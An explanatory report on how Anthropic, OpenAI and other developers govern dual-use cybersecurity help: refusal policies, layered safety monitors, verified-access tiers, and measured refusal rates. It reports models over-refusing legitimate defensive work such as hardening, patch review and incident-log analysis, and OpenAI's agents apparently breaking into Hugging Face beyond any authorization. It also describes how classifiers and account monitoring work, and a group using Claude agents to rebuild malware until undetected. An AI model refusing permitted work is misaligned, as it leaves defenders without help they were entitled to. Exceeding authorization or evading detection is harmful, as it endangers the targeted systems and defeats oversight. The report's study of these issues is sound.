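OpenAI also makes an asymmetry argument, but reaches the opposite conclusion from Anthropic. In July it judged that broad access to dual-use cybersecurity abilities was a net benefit, because its tests suggested that models were better at finding and fixing flaws than at carrying out complete attacks on well-protected targets. The two arguments are compatible because Anthropic compared what attackers and defenders gain from particular actions, most of them offensive, while OpenAI weighed broad access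 to dual-use abilities as a whole.

OpenAI's argument depends on a balance of abilities that has since changed, and a rule based on a model's weakness at attacking has to change when that weakness disappears. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that its next model, Astra, had reached the company's "Critical" level for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws and develop exploits for them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI concluded that such a model needs stronger safeguards.

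### How OpenAI applies its rules

OpenAI trains its models to refuse plainly criminal requests. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* gives the example of stealing credentials. When Russian-speaking criminals used the models, the models refused requests that OpenAI described as clearly malicious and without any legitimate application, but the criminals could still get help with pieces of code that also had honest uses.

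OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* describes a related case involving Korean-language malware. Many of the requests involved ordinary debugging, cryptography or browser development, and OpenAI placed them in a "gray zone" because they take on a different meaning when a known attacker makes them. The company closed the accounts and found no evidence that the model had given the group abilities beyond what was publicly available. It identified the abuse from the pattern of activity, which a filter examining each request separately could easily have missed.

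The monitors on GPT-5.6 work in two stages. A fast classifier first decides whether a conversation concerns cybersecurity. If it does, a second model reasons about where an answer falls in OpenAI's list of threats and blocks the answer if the risk is too high. On the two larger GPT-5.6 models, a further classifier watches the main model's internal activity and can pause an answer midway while another check decides whether it is harmful. The first stage only identifies the subject, so mentioning packing does not necessarily lead to a block.

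OpenAI also examines accounts over time. Repeated attempts to build chains of exploits can lead to closer monitoring, tighter blocking or a ban, even if each request could have had a legitimate purpose. Such a pattern is indirect evidence of intent and can be misleading. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* warns that the automated safeguards on its most capable cybersecurity models may occasionally flag legitimate research.

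A user's identity affects whether a request is completed more than its wording does. Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses security researchers’ requests far less often* (2026) reports results on OpenAI's own set of requests involving exploit chains, bypassed logins and similar tasks. The standard version of GPT-5.6 completed 1.5% of them, and the version for vetted professionals completed 95%.

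The Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how it wants its models to behave, is more general. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a new version on 29 October 2026, organized around five values, including harm minimization and faithfulness to human intent. Minimizing harm means respecting firm safety boundaries and considering an action's foreseeable consequences, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). A new subsection called "consider context carefully" explains how the model should use conversations, stored memories and other evidence to understand what a person wants.

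For a packing request, that guidance could favour a user whose earlier conversations were all about building a particular game. A long history is harder to fake than a one-sentence claim to work for a studio, though a patient criminal could build one. The Spec guides the model, but a separate monitor can still block the model's answer.

### Thresholds at Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft

Other developers also use uplift and effect as criteria, but in frameworks for deciding when a whole model needs stronger safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum reproduced several of these frameworks in February 2026. Google DeepMind's threshold is a model that provides "sufficient uplift" with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale. Meta instead describes outcomes, such as automatically breaking into a well-protected corporate network, or automatically finding and exploiting critical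 unknown flaws before defenders can patch them. Microsoft uses graded levels, and a model at the lowest level can gather public information about threats but "cannot meaningfully plan or execute a cyberattack".

Outcomes such as those Meta uses are tied directly to real damage, but developers find it hard to define scenarios that are realistic and complete. Abilities are easier to test, although a test score may not reflect what a criminal would achieve. Most frameworks focus on abilities, particularly whether a model lets people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks and whether it can complete an attack without human help.

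The focus on beginners differs from Anthropic's scale, which reserves its top score for expert-level output or help that speeds up experts. The choice affects how severe a model's help with obfuscation appears. A beginner who has never hidden a program from antivirus software could gain a lot from a model, while an established gang that writes its own packers might only save time. The Forum also leaves open how to count small amounts of help to many beginners, which could matter more in total than a large amount of help to one group.

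The table compares these thresholds with the rules for individual requests. A threshold can lead a developer to add classifiers to a model, but users can't tell from the threshold whether the model will help them pack a program.

| Rule | Main criteria | Obfuscation, packing, DRM or PoCs named? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Fable 5 classifiers | Technique, with uplift for vulnerability finding | Obfuscation and packing, both prohibited |
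| Anthropic: Opus and Sonnet safeguards | Technique and whether it has a legitimate defensive use | None |
| Anthropic: usage policy on computer systems | Authorization | None |
| OpenAI: Cyber Abuse Policy definition | Effect, intent and authorization | None |
| OpenAI: GPT-5.6 policy as its system card describes it | Malicious use, the model's autonomy and the target | None |
| Google DeepMind: first cyber threshold | Uplift and scale of harm | None |
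| Meta: cyber thresholds | Effect | None |

A rule that names no technique leaves more to the judgment of whoever applies it. A developer who packs a game has a good argument that OpenAI's definition allows it, but can't cite a specific sentence in support. Anthropic's list does include a relevant sentence, which appears to count against the developer.

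## Access programs for verified security professionals

Security professionals can apply to Anthropic or OpenAI for verified access if these rules block their work. An application can include evidence that isn't available to a classifier, such as a passport, a professional accreditation or a company's registration number.

### Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

Until October 2026 Anthropic ran two programs. Project Glasswing gave the Claude Mythos models to organisations that secure critical software. It began in April with Apple, Google, Microsoft and other large partners, plus more than 40 other organisations, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). The original Cyber Verification Program loosened the safeguards on the Opus and Sonnet models for vetted security teams. On 6 October Anthropic merged the two into a revised Cyber Verification Program with three tiers.

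Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, as Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026) reports. The figure comes from a survey of some partners, and it doesn't show how many of the flaws they fixed or would have found with other tools. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) acknowledges that the company's publicly available models "block most cyber work". Anyone can still use them to review code, patch known flaws and sort security alerts, but professionals may need verified access for work beyond that.

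The table follows the program's help page, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Incident response, malware analysis, writing detection rules, confirming reported flaws | Authorized penetration testing, imitating attackers, developing exploits and offensive tools | Authorized testing of critical infrastructure, research into the most severe techniques |
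| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Maximum users | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

Every tier includes the same models, so a higher tier changes only which tasks the safeguards allow. Specialized Access is for teams that test systems such as power grids, flight systems and interbank transfer systems. Running a power grid does not by itself qualify a company for this tier, and Anthropic expects most infrastructure operators to need only Defense Access.

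Anthropic also asks for more proof at higher tiers. An individual applying for Defense Access shows a government identity document and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation gives its legal name, address and registration number. Both describe their security work in their own words.

To get Red Team Access, a company's own testing team must name its leader and show that the company has a serious security program, for example with a recognised certificate or a paid bug bounty that has run for a year. The team must also confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, and provide evidence of skill, such as professional certifications, published research or a redacted test report.

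A penetration-testing firm can qualify with one piece of evidence in its own name, such as a testing accreditation or recent credit for reporting a CVE. A smaller firm without such evidence needs a business registration at least a year old, two certified testers, public information about its services, and a redacted contract, report or client reference from the past 12 months. Meeting these conditions doesn't guarantee approval. For Specialized Access, Anthropic and the US government review each new applicant together, and the applicant must explain what it cannot do with Red Team Access.

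Under an earlier October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), Anthropic can reject an organisation if its main business is not defensive or its identity cannot be confirmed. Anthropic also considers whether local law could force the organisation to hand over its access, and it is more cautious with suppliers to armies, intelligence agencies and police forces. These conditions resemble the end-user limits in export rules, but Anthropic chose them itself.

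Members generally have to let Anthropic retain their prompts and the model's answers so it can look for misuse. Organisations that already have an exemption for the Fable or Mythos models can use the program for internal work without retention.

Approval initially covers only internal use, meaning work on the organisation's own code, products and infrastructure. Bug bounty research also counts as internal if the researcher works independently rather than for a client. Testing firms work mainly for clients, so they need a second approval. They can get one for a managed service, in which their staff operate Claude and the client receives only a finished report or patch. Anthropic also accepts applications for defensive products whose customers can't direct the model or see its raw output, but not yet for products that let customers prompt it.

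Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that a malicious user with direct access to a model can try to steer it towards an attack, while someone who can receive only a patch or a security alert has far less opportunity to do so.

### What stays prohibited, and whether any tier allows defense evasion

Anthropic rules out certain activities for all members, whatever their tier. They include:

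- wiping data or disabling devices on a large scale
- overloading a service to knock it offline
- causing damage in the physical world
- extorting victims
- interfering with elections
- anything for which the user states a malicious purpose

Apart from the last item, which depends on what the user says, the list almost entirely describes effects. It does not mention exploits, malware, obfuscation or packing. The request categories for Fable 5, by contrast, name techniques. A list of effects suits professional testers, who need an attacker's methods but not the damage. Its weakness is that the damage usually comes after the model has answered, and a competent criminal will not state a malicious purpose.

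None of the three tiers explicitly includes defense evasion. The list of prohibited activities doesn't mention it either, but Anthropic describes that list as covering only "some activity", so the omission doesn't mean evasion is allowed. Red Team Access is the most likely tier to include it, because that tier covers imitating attackers and developing offensive tools, and a realistic imitation often involves hiding from the client's monitoring. Anthropic could also count some evasion methods among the "highest-severity techniques" that it reserves for Specialized Access.

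The earlier program's limits were clearer. Anthropic's September approval email, *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), told a new member that ransomware, mass data theft and command-and-control infrastructure remained blocked. Red teams routinely use command-and-control software to direct the machines they have compromised. The October list no longer mentions command-and-control, which suggests that Anthropic wanted to let professional testers do more.

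The program offers less to a game studio that wants to pack its own product. Anthropic lets companies give Defense Access to developers who do "security or security-adjacent work", but none of the tasks listed for that tier involves protecting commercial software from copying. Claude might refuse to help with the packer even if the studio is approved for its ordinary security work.

### From Trusted Access for Cyber to Daybreak

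OpenAI started its access program in February 2026 alongside GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) explains that someone who asks a model to "find vulnerabilities in my code" may want to fix the flaws or exploit them. Restrictions meant to prevent exploitation had also obstructed people trying to fix flaws. Individuals could verify their identity to reduce these obstructions, and selected teams could ask for more permissive models.

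In April OpenAI added more tiers to its access program and introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its main model trained to refuse fewer security requests. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reported that OpenAI planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, while Anthropic was giving Mythos Preview to only about 40 organisations.

GPT-5.5-Cyber followed in May for red teaming and penetration testing. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) states that the safeguards on ordinary trusted access continued to block credential theft, "stealth", malware deployment and attacks on other people's systems. OpenAI did not define "stealth", but the term is close to defense evasion.

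On 10 August OpenAI reorganized the program into two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. Blue is for defensive work such as malware analysis, incident response and checking patches. Red is for authorized security testing and advanced vulnerability research. OpenAI now lists the following access, where "reduced" means that the model or its safeguards refuse fewer requests.

| Models | Without approval | Blue | Red |
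|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Standard | Reduced | Reduced |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | Standard | Standard, with an exception | Reduced |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard | Standard | Reduced |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced, existing users only |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced, with separate approval |

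In OpenAI's program, Blue users get reduced refusals only on older models, unless their organisation also has approval for Red. In Anthropic's program, even the lowest tier includes a Mythos model. OpenAI controls access to its strongest security abilities mainly by model, while Anthropic does so by task.

Individuals can apply for Blue but not Red, although OpenAI says a few may have Red as an exception. They must be at least 18 and pass an identity check that includes a government document, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. Organisations may have to describe their security capabilities and the work they want to do. OpenAI publishes no list of accepted certificates or accreditations comparable to Anthropic's. It also considers an applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", which leaves it considerable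 discretion.

Approval for OpenAI's Daybreak does not entitle a customer to zero data retention, which means OpenAI does not store prompts and answers. An organisation with zero data retention must set up another system, Private Safety Processing, before it can use GPT-6 Cyber.

Daybreak is for internal use, and members may not resell it or build it into services for customers. OpenAI handles such services through a partner program. By August, Accenture, IBM, CrowdStrike, Cisco and Palo Alto Networks could put the models into security products and client work, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model*.

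OpenAI's Cyber Abuse Policy still applies in both tiers and, like Anthropic's list for verified users, does not name specific techniques. The current Daybreak rules do not specify whether Red users may ask for help with obfuscation or packing, or whether the May block on stealth still applies.

### OpenAI's completion test

OpenAI's test of advanced security requests, such as building exploit chains, compared the standard and professional versions of GPT-5.6, Blue access, and the older GPT-5.5-Cyber. OpenAI published the full results when it launched Blue and Red.

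| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Red | 95.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard safeguards | 1.5% |

Blue removes the separate safeguards that screen requests to GPT-5.6 Sol, but this raised the completion rate by only half a percentage point (last two rows). Almost all the remaining refusals must therefore come from the model's own training. OpenAI had to train a different model to change that, so Red offers GPT-5.6-Cyber and not just a looser filter.

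The 2.0% comes from a test of advanced offensive work, which leaves out the defensive tasks OpenAI designed Blue for. A malware analyst might notice a large improvement that these figures don't capture.

The test also measures how often the model complies with requests, not how good its responses are. A response could contain code that fails, so the 95.0% is weak evidence of how much uplift the model gives. OpenAI used separate tests for ability, and on one of them GPT-5.6-Cyber did worse than GPT-5.6 Sol, partly because it sometimes wrote shorter vulnerability reports.

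OpenAI did not publish the number of requests, how many described authorized work, or how often the models completed requests they should have refused. A rate of 95.0% would be close to ideal if all the requests were legitimate, but if some came with no sign of permission, it would mean that preventing misuse depended on OpenAI having admitted the right people.

### Identity, job and task

Verification could establish a user's identity, their job, and whether the owner of a particular system has authorized a particular task. Someone whose identity and job have been verified may still lack authorization for a task. For example, an accredited tester might ask a model on Friday for an exploit to use against a client's mail server with the client's permission, then ask on Saturday for the same exploit to use against a former employer without permission.

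| Question | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who is the user? | Checks identity documents or business details | Checks identity documents or reviews the organisation |
| What is the user's job? | Accepts a description for Defense Access, but asks for evidence for the higher tiers | Reviews the stated work and the organisation's capabilities |
| Is this task authorized? | Asks some applicants to confirm that they get permission for each test | Makes the user responsible for staying within permission |

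Both programs check identity directly. Anthropic's Red Team tier also checks the applicant's job fairly thoroughly, while Defense Access relies more on the applicant's own account of it. Neither company describes any routine check of the contract or scope behind each task. Anthropic requires in-house red teams to confirm advance permission, but this concerns their general practice rather than individual tasks. A redacted contract from last year shows that a firm had a client, but doesn't show that the current target has agreed to be tested.

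OpenAI acknowledged this gap in May, when it wrote that wider access would require more confidence about who is using a model, "what systems they are targeting, and whether the work is authorized". Its closest tool is permission profiles in Codex, which let customers restrict an AI agent to listed systems and actions. A tester could copy the scope of a contract into a profile, and the software would enforce it. This would prevent accidents, but a dishonest tester could enter any scope. OpenAI recommends these profiles to Daybreak users but does not require them.

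Enforcing the scope in software also protects against mistakes by the model. Axios reported in August that OpenAI was still investigating how its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Verifying the person in charge would not have prevented that if the agents went beyond what anyone had authorized. OpenAI said GPT-5.6-Cyber was not involved, and it advises customers to run security agents in isolated environments without access to the open internet.

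After approval, both companies rely mainly on monitoring to catch unauthorized work. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access if a member's activity violates its policies. A long series of requests aimed at a company that is not a member's client would look suspicious, but only if the provider knew who the member's clients were.

### Cobalt Strike as a precedent

The security industry tried vetting customers long before AI companies did. Cobalt Strike, which Raphael Mudge released in 2012, is a commercial program that simulates attacks. Red teams use it to control computers they have broken into, move through a client's network and test whether the defenders notice. Its current owner, Fortra, vets buyers before selling them a licence.

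Ransomware gangs and state-sponsored hackers got around the vetting for years by using cracked copies with the licence check disabled. Fortra could refuse a suspicious buyer, but it could not switch off a copy already running on a criminal's server.

In March 2023, Microsoft, Fortra and Health-ISAC, a security group for the health industry, obtained an order from a federal court in New York that let them disrupt the domains and internet addresses criminals used to run cracked copies of Cobalt Strike, Fortra's security testing tool. They relied partly on copyright claims. They linked ransomware associated with the cracked copies to more than 68 attacks on healthcare organisations in over 19 countries.

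Police followed in June 2024 with Operation Morpheus, which Britain's National Crime Agency led and Europol coordinated. In one week, investigators reported 690 internet addresses in 27 countries to the companies hosting them, and those companies took 593 offline.

Fortra announced in March 2025 that the number of unauthorized copies it observed had fallen by 80% in two years. The partners had also seized more than 200 malicious domains. Fortra has an interest in presenting the campaign as a success, and fewer cracked copies do not necessarily mean fewer attacks. Microsoft had already reported in 2022 that some groups were turning to Sliver, a free alternative that anyone can download.

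The courts and police acted against unauthorized copies of the product and the servers behind them, but they left the product on the market, and licensed testers could keep using it. Enforcement took a great deal of work because buyers were vetted only at the sale, and copies could then spread to people no one had vetted.

A hosted AI model is easier to control than a downloadable tool like Fortra's Cobalt Strike. Customers never receive the model, so nobody can make a cracked copy without first stealing the weights. The provider can close an account at once and can usually see what members ask, while Fortra could not see how people used its tool. Developers of models with downloadable weights, however, have no more control over existing copies than Fortra had. Criminals can also switch from a restricted model to a comparable open one, as some switched from Cobalt Strike to Sliver.

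### Limits on independent researchers and small firms

Individuals can apply only for the lowest tier in either program, however skilled they are. This affects bug bounty hunters and self-employed testers, who may need a working exploit to convince a vendor that a flaw is serious. Anthropic's Defense Access covers confirming vulnerabilities, but exploit development requires Red Team Access. A self-employed tester who registers a company still needs an accreditation or another accepted proof, because Anthropic's published conditions for small firms otherwise require two certified testers.

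One argument for the restriction is practical. Anthropic requires Red Team members to use company-controlled devices, restrict outgoing network connections and pass background checks. Organisations can enforce these rules on their staff, but an individual would have nobody else to enforce them. However, the rules concern account security and aren't evidence that individuals are more likely to misuse an account.

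Both companies have offered partial remedies. Anthropic includes Mythos models in Defense Access. OpenAI says it is working to reduce refusals on Astra for Blue users, who for now must choose between its newer models with standard safeguards and older models with looser ones.

Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* (2026) reports that high prices and changing access rules kept many small companies from using the most advanced models consistently, although the experts it interviewed thought that good defence did not require them. Anthropic's main answer is to put Mythos into security products that these companies already use. It has also set aside $35 million in credits for organisations that help secure open-source software.

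### Privacy of retained security work

A security team's prompts can contain details of unpatched flaws, network plans and confidential client data. A provider that stores them holds information attackers would want to steal. Storing the prompts may also conflict with a tester's contract, since many clients restrict where their data can go.

Anthropic introduced a 30-day retention rule for its Mythos-class models in June. According to CX Today's *Fable 5's Double Exposure*, the company could keep flagged conversations for up to two years, and Microsoft reportedly restricted its employees' use of Fable 5 while lawyers reviewed the terms.

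Anthropic replies that its classifiers can detect some misuse, such as a spying campaign, only by examining many requests together. By default, its staff can't read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can open one if, for example, an automated system has flagged it, and a tamper-proof log records every such access. These controls protect the conversations from curious or abusive staff more than from a court order or a break-in.

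Business customers continued to object. In September, a month after OpenAI announced Private Safety Processing, Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which will let eligible organisations keep the data in cloud storage they control. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) describes Anthropic's move as a response to this pressure. The headline is premature, because Anthropic's system was not yet generally available when the revised program began in October. Monitoring without retention reduces the risk from stored data, but the work is not fully private because software must still read each prompt.

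### Private companies as gatekeepers

Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argued in June that AI companies now help decide which defenders get the best tools. Organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. The AI companies also profit from these programs, and a security vendor with access could find flaws or build products that a rival without it could not.

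OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) rejects the idea of centrally deciding "who gets to defend themselves" and promises clear, objective criteria such as identity checks, with more automation over time. That promise fits Blue better than Red, which has no public checklist. Applicants who fail an identity check have little recourse, since OpenAI's support staff can't override the decision or explain the checks behind it.

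Anthropic publishes more detailed criteria and lets rejected applicants try again after seven days, but it keeps "sole discretion" to withdraw access. When it launched Glasswing, it suggested that an independent body with public and private members might eventually be the best home for such large security projects. No such body decides who enters the current program. The US government provides the outside check for Specialized Access. This gives the decision some public authority, but a power company in Europe or Asia may not want that government to have a say in how it tests its network.

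### Stolen accounts

A stolen account is worth more to a criminal if it belongs to an approved user. The criminal gets the looser safeguards without passing the checks, and the requests appear to come from someone trusted.

Both companies address this mainly with stricter login rules. Anthropic requires multi-factor authentication in every tier. Red Team and Specialized members must already use a phishing-resistant form, in which a fake login page can't capture anything useful, and Defense members must do so from 15 December 2026. Defense Access will also stop accepting API keys that day. Programs use these long passwords to reach a model, and developers sometimes leak them by accident.

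OpenAI requires individual members to own a physical security key by 1 October, a deadline it postponed from 1 September. Its account-protection system turns off password login, and anyone who recovers an account with a backup code must wait 48 hours. Support staff can't bypass these rules, so a member who loses every key and code may lose the account permanently.

The checks can also fail before anyone steals an account. OpenAI found a technical fault in its verification process, revoked the affected Blue users' access and asked them to reapply. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access*, the application form for businesses, says its measures "are not expected to prevent all potential misuse". A security key keeps out a thief who has stolen a password, but an approved employee can still lend the account to someone else.

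## The cost of wrong refusals and missed misuse

Identity checks and login rules make attackers rarer among approved users, but most people who ask a model about security have no approved account. A provider therefore has to decide how many honest requests it will block to stop one malicious request. The answer depends heavily on how rare malicious requests are.

### Why most blocks can be wrong

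This example uses hypothetical numbers. Suppose a provider receives 1,000,000 security requests, and its classifier catches 95% of the malicious ones and wrongly blocks 5% of the rest. The table compares a public service, where 1% of requests are malicious, with a group of verified users, where the share might be 0.1%.

| | Public service | Verified users |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious requests | 10,000 | 1,000 |
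| Malicious requests blocked | 9,500 | 950 |
| Malicious requests missed | 500 | 50 |
| Legitimate requests blocked | 49,500 | 49,950 |
| Share of blocks that are correct | 16% | 1.9% |

The classifier correctly labels 95% of honest requests and 95% of malicious ones, but about five in six of the requests it blocks on the public service are honest, because honest users far outnumber attackers. Attackers are even rarer among verified users, so nearly all the requests it blocks there are honest.

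A provider can have good reason to accept false refusals. On the public service, it wrongly refuses about five legitimate requests for every malicious one it stops, which is worthwhile if a malicious request does, on average, more than five times as much harm as a false refusal. Among verified users, a malicious request would have to do about 53 times as much harm as a false refusal.

The choice of threshold depends on how many more malicious and legitimate requests a stricter setting would block. Suppose a stricter setting caught 99% of malicious requests but blocked 20% of legitimate ones. On the public service, it would stop 400 more malicious requests and block 148,500 more legitimate ones, or about 371 legitimate requests for each malicious one. Among verified users, the ratio would be about 3,700 to one. A provider should stop tightening when the extra refusals would do more harm than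 the misuse they prevent. That usually means a looser threshold for verified users, unless their accounts give access to much more dangerous help.

The best threshold also depends on the kind of request. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes scoring requests on five properties: how often legitimate users can be expected to make them, how much they contribute to an attack, their risk, their benefit to defenders and their technical complexity.

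The calculation leaves out repeated attempts. If each malicious request has an independent 5% chance of getting through, an attacker who tries ten times has about a 40% chance of succeeding at least once. A provider can detect the repeated attempts by looking at the whole account, whereas a stricter threshold for single requests would only lower the attacker's chance of success.

### How often models refuse defenders

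Researchers can measure false refusals by sending models requests they know are legitimate. Meta's CyberSecEval 2 did this in 2024 with synthetic prompts. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) used 2,390 real prompts from a competition in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers.

Campbell and colleagues found that three models from 2024 refused 12.2% of the prompts in their study. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and the open-weight Llama 3.3 6.6%. The researchers counted vague answers and advice to consult a professional as refusals, so the share of outright refusals was lower. The models refused 43.8% of requests about hardening a system against attack and 34.3% of those about analyzing malware, but none about reading logs.

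The models refused 30.5% of prompts with words such as "exploit" or "payload", against 11.2% of other prompts. The words were only part of the cause. A program that predicted refusals from a prompt's overall meaning scored 0.827, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, while one that used only whether the prompt contained attack terms or a claim of authorization scored 0.572. Defensive work often resembles an attack, and the models seem to have refused prompts because of that resemblance.

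The models refused more often when prompts stated authorization. They refused 21.8% of prompts that mentioned being on the defending team or taking part in the competition, and 11.6% of the others. Campbell and colleagues suggest that models associate such claims with jailbreaks. When they removed the claims from refused prompts, the refusal rate for those tasks fell to 13.7%, though repeating only the refused prompts would lower the rate somewhat by chance. They also report a 50% refusal rate for prompts with both attack terms and a claim of authorization, but this is weak evidence because the published percentages imply only about ten such prompts.

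*CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026) tested ten newer models in November. The researchers built 430 tasks from real vulnerabilities and hacking-competition puzzles. In separate requests, they asked each model to find and explain the flaw, write a proof of concept (PoC), and write a working exploit. Three security experts scored each PoC from 1 to 4, giving higher scores to those that needed less work to become an attack. The researchers treated explanations as safe, along with PoCs that scored 1 or 2, and treated everything else as risky.

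Five of the seven closed models, which users can reach only through a provider, refused every risky request but also refused between 28% and 62% of the safe ones. None of the ten models was good at telling the two kinds of PoC apart.

| Model | Lower-risk PoCs refused (of 157) | Higher-risk PoCs refused (of 273) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 100% |
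| Claude Opus 4.8 | 93.0% | 75.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.8% | 12.8% |
| GLM 5.3, MiMo V2.6 Pro, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (open-weight) | Almost none | Almost none |

GPT-6 Astra came closest to the researchers' ideal, but it did so by treating all requests of the same type alike. It helped with all but five of the 430 requests for explanations and refused every request for a proof of concept or an exploit. Opus 5.5 also refused about half of the requests to find and explain a flaw.

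These rates depend on how Saebo and colleagues counted. They recorded a refusal whenever Anthropic's system passed a request to a weaker model, even though a real user might still have received some help from that model. These handoffs account for all but five of Opus 5.5's refusals. Experts also disagreed about the boundary between safe and risky, with one putting a PoC on the safe side and another putting it on the risky side in about 18% of paired comparisons. A classifier trained on such judgments would reproduce that disagreement.

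The scores tracked how useful a PoC was to an attacker. When the researchers gave DeepSeek's model a finished PoC with a score of 4, it produced a working exploit in 26 of 27 tasks, compared with 15 without the PoC.

Separate filters and handovers to weaker models caused 99.5% of the closed models' refusals, and the models themselves declined only 28 times. Changing the filters is therefore the quickest way to reduce false refusals in these products. In 12 cases, the refusal came only after Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.6 Terra had already left a working proof of concept or exploit in the user's files.

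Saebo and colleagues also added a sentence of unverified context to 50 of the tasks, such as that the user was testing a client's systems or working on a lab assignment. Three of the five models they tested this way barely changed. Opus 5.5 went from helping with 53.4% of safe requests to between 37.0% and 50.7%, depending on the sentence. GPT-5.6 Terra went from refusing 54.5% of risky requests to between 20.8% and 50.6%.

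Refusals were much rarer in an earlier test. *PentestEval* (2025) recorded 6 refusals (0.93%) in 648 attempts to have models, including Claude 3.7 and GPT-4o, write or revise exploits. The tasks were different, but the size of the gap suggests that providers have become much stricter with this kind of work.

Companies' system cards contain more information about how much their safeguards block than about whether the blocks are correct. Without safeguards, Claude Opus 4.8 could reproduce nearly 80% of known vulnerabilities in open-source projects from a general description, but with them it could reproduce only 1%, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic’s new model is Mythos on a leash*. Neither that result nor OpenAI's completion test measures how many administrators would be refused when they need to test a patch.

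The result for Opus 4.8 also depended on the test. In Saebo and colleagues' later experiment, the model completed 21.6% of the risky tasks whose results they could check.

### What blocked professionals describe

Individual accounts show the harm a refusal does, but they can't establish how common false refusals are, because people rarely write about a request that went smoothly.

*I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* (Helton, 2026) describes a wrong refusal and a failure to refuse that happened within days of each other. In April, Claude Code blocked a question about new settings for git hooks, small programs that run automatically when a developer saves or shares code. Helton applied to Anthropic's original Cyber Verification Program and soon received approval for dual-use work. The approval excluded ransomware, but Claude wrote some anyway. Helton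 wrote that the verification process "wasn't exactly robust", and Anthropic has since replaced that version of the program.

In November a developer asked Claude Code to look for simple security flaws in their own project. It found one that took a single line to fix, then stopped and pointed to the verification program. The developer finished the review with GLM 5.3, an open-weight model hosted in the EU. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *Claudes Cyber-Schutz bremst Security-Arbeit* that Anthropic's usage policy allowed this work. The developer did not say which Claude model was involved.

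Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Coursera, had a similar experience when his team reviewed its own open-source agent, OpenWorker. In *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security*, he writes that Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both balked, one by stopping early and the other by trying to hand over to a less capable model. The team then used two open-weight models, Kimi K3 and GLM 5.2. Ng has a stake in the comparison because OpenWorker is meant to work with any company's models.

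Other professionals put up with weaker tools. Krell, a practitioner at Suzu Labs, told SC Media that he still used Opus 4.6 for security work because newer models increasingly blocked legitimate analysis of exploit code.

A refusal does the most harm during an attack. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the company's responders had more than 17,000 recorded events to analyze. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), commercial models blocked the work because the logs were full of real attack commands. The team switched to GLM-5.2 on its own machines, which also kept stolen credentials from leaving the company. Hugging Face advised defenders to have a capable model of their own ready before an incident, but did not conclude that hosted models should drop their safeguards.

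### Misuse that got through

The providers' threat reports describe the opposite error, missed misuse. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The operations included both obfuscation and exploit writing.

A Russian espionage group used Claude to monitor whether security products detected its malware. When one did, AI agents modified and rebuilt the malware until it was no longer detected. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. This is the clearest evidence for treating defense evasion as dangerous, because detection normally forces attackers to spend time and money on new tools. The case is very different, though, from a single request to pack a program.

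Chinese-speaking operators, at least two of them undergraduates, searched continuously for flaws in security products and network equipment. One of their automated processes found more than a dozen possible zero-days (flaws unknown to the vendor) in a month, and the group developed working exploits for several families of equipment. A French-speaking hacktivist used Claude to develop an exploit for a previously undocumented WordPress flaw. The hacktivist worked alone and broke into at least 14 of 42 targeted organisations.

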